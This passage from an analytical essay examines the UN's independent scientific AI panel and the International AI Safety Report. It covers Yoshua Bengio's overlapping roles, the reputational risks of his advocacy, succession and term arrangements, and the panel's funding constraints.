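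More than thirty delegations spoke at the panel's June briefing, including Russia, China, Iran and the EU, and nearly all welcomed its work. The United States did not speak. Their support is evidence that governments want such a body, but there is little evidence so far that either panel has changed a law or a negotiated text. The first real opportunity to do so comes in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance, with the panel's first full annual report available to them.

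### One scientist in several roles

Besides leading the two assessments, Bengio is a professor in Montreal and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. In October 2026 he published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Yoshua Bengio's standing has helped both panels. He is the world's most cited computer scientist, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, so nobody can plausibly say he does not understand the technology. His standing let him ask more than 100 experts, as well as competing companies, to work on a report that had no legal status. Campaigning has done him little harm so far. He publicly backed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, while he was chairing the first safety report, but governments went on nominating advisers for the next edition,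 and the members of the UN panel elected him co-chair in March 2026. The Trump administration's general objection to international authority over AI explains the absence of the United States more simply than his views do.

The October essay may be riskier. The experiments on climate scientists suggest that how much advocacy hurts scientists depends on what they ask for, and this request concerns people both bodies depend on. Staff at AI companies review the safety report, and four UN panel members work for large technology firms. He gives this advice in a personal capacity, but a company or government that dislikes it may not separate it from the work he chairs.

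In climate science, James Hansen testified, campaigned and made bold forecasts, while others chaired the IPCC and defended its procedures. The IPCC therefore did not have to answer for Hansen when colleagues thought he had gone too far. If critics decide that Bengio has gone too far, they can hold it against two assessments.

LawZero adds a further complication because its research rests on the view that AI agents with goals of their own are dangerous, and the September brief supports that view. Tucker and colleagues say that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of its most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity. Thirty-nine other people worked on the panel's reports, and Bengio may be right about agents. Even so, the panel could protect itself by having someone else lead its work on agents and by publishing how it chooses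 topics.

### Who would come next

The UN panel has a way to replace Bengio. Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may elect up to three vice-chairs. If he left, Ressa would remain as co-chair, but she is a journalist, so the panel would need another prominent AI researcher to explain technical findings with the same authority.

The whole membership is harder to replace. All 40 terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, so everyone could leave on the same day. Eisenhower's science committee avoided this with staggered terms. The resolution has no rule on reappointment or on filling a seat after a resignation. The General Assembly is also due to review the panel in its session starting in September 2027, and may then decide whether to continue it. That decision does not need every country's consent, which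 makes the panel less vulnerable to one hostile government than the IPCC is.

Lack of money may threaten the panel more than votes do. The resolution directs the UN to support the panel "within existing resources", and at the July launch Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN was short of cash because members pay late or not in full. Bengio credited an April meeting in Madrid with getting the July report finished on time, and asked delegates to fund more such meetings.

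The safety report has already survived some turnover. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who led the work on the first edition under Bengio, became advisers during the planning of the second, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers. Replacing Bengio as chair may be harder, since the 2026 edition lists no deputy and its account of how the report is made includes no procedure for choosing a successor. Britain picked Bengio and would presumably pick the next chair, which some of the other governments might resent.

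Pouget and colleagues anticipated this in 2024 and suggested three permanent homes for the report. The network of safety institutes was the obvious successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had experience but a limited membership. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less politically contentious but had less money. The British institute and Mila still shared the secretariat for the 2026 edition.
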